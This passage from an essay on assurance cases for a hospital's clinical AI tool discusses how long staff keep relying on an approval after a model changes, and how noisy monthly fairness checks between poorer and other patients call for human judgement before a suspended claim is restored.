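*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes tracking the assumptions behind a system's security and measuring "invalidation latency", in effect how long people keep relying on an assumption after it has failed. This measure would also be useful for assurance cases. If the vendor changes the model on Monday and the hospital suspends the affected claims on Friday, the latency is four days, during which nurses relied on an approval given for the earlier model.

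Automation can shorten the delay. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues recommend building pass-or-fail tests into development, and Lee and colleagues describe software that updates a safety case after each round of design or testing. In their scheme, a government body or accredited third party then checks the case, and a registry stores the approved versions. The outside check matters because a program can update a number without testing whether it is still the right one to use.

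Suppose the hospital's software recalculates the gap every month and marks the goal claim as failed if the gap exceeds five points. In a typical month, 30 seriously ill patients arrive from the poorest districts and 90 from elsewhere. If the tool misses 7% of each group on average, chance alone will push the gap above the limit about one month in six. If it misses 17% of the poorer patients and 7% of the others on average, the software will report a pass about one month in four. Staff who see two false alarms a year may start to ignore them, and managers may treat a run of passes as proof. Someone who understands the figures has to decide how many months to combine and what counts as a real change.

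The software could also keep reporting passes if doctors became slower to admit poorer patients to intensive care, and only a person who questioned the claim that the records are reliable would notice. A sensible arrangement would let the software suspend a claim automatically but require a named person to reread the warrant and the latest result before restoring it.
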